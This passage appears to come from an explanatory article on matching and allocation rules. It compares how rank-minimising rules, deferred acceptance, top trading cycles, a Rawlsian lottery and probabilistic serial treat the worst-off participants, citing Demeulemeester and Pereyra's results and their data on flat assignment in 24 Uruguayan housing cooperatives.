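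Theoretical results are similar for large markets where rankings are random and independent. The matching with the smallest sum gives about half of the students their first choice, a quarter their second, an eighth their third, and so on. With a thousand students and a thousand single-place schools, the worst-placed student therefore gets about their tenth choice, compared with roughly their 48th under deferred acceptance and one somewhere in the lower half of their list under top trading cycles.

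Directly minimising the worst rank improves only a little on the tenth choice. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that in large markets the expected worst rank is at most about the natural logarithm of the number of people plus 2.8, which is below 10 for a thousand people. Their simulations suggest it is closer to the logarithm plus 1, or about 8. Minimising the sum of ranks leaves only about four students in a thousand with something worse than their eighth choice, so few need the extra protection.

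Real preferences overlap more than random ones, which makes the worst-off harder to protect. Demeulemeester and Pereyra applied their lottery rule to 408 families' rankings of flats in 24 Uruguayan cooperatives. They compared it with probabilistic serial, a standard lottery rule in which each family collects shares of its favourite remaining flat at the same speed until the shares run out. A family's share of a flat is its chance of getting it.

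| Families in the cooperative | Worst possible rank, Rawlsian lottery | Worst possible rank, probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 26 | 13 | 26 |
| 28 | 8 | 28 |
| 40 | 11 | 40 |
| 42 | 33 | 42 |

Probabilistic serial gave at least one family some chance of its last choice in 22 of the 24 cooperatives, and these chances weren't always tiny. The Rawlsian lottery did so in three. In a cooperative of 39 families, the Rawlsian lottery gave every family its 14th choice or better, while under probabilistic serial about eight families could expect something worse.

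Fewer families get their first choice under the Rawlsian lottery. Even so, an average of 35 percent of the families in a cooperative had a better chance of getting one of their top choices under it, however many choices were counted as top. Only 9 percent had a better chance by the same test under probabilistic serial. The gains were similar, at 3.3 and 3.7 places respectively. For the remaining families, the comparison depends on how much they value each rank.

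The cooperatives' existing rule always reaches the same worst rank as the Rawlsian lottery, since both minimise it first. But in nine cooperatives, the lottery left fewer families at that rank. In the one with 26 families, one family got its 13th choice under the lottery, compared with two under the existing rule. The existing rule gave more families their first choice. In the cooperatives, the difference is about one family per building. Repaired MinMax and leximin differ in the same way on delegations.

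Demeulemeester and Pereyra also simulated cooperatives, varying how similar families' tastes were. When tastes were independent, the worst rank under the Rawlsian lottery was on average 29 percent of the way down the list. The average rose to 51 percent with moderate agreement and 97 percent when nearly everyone wanted the same flats, because some family then has to take the least wanted flat.
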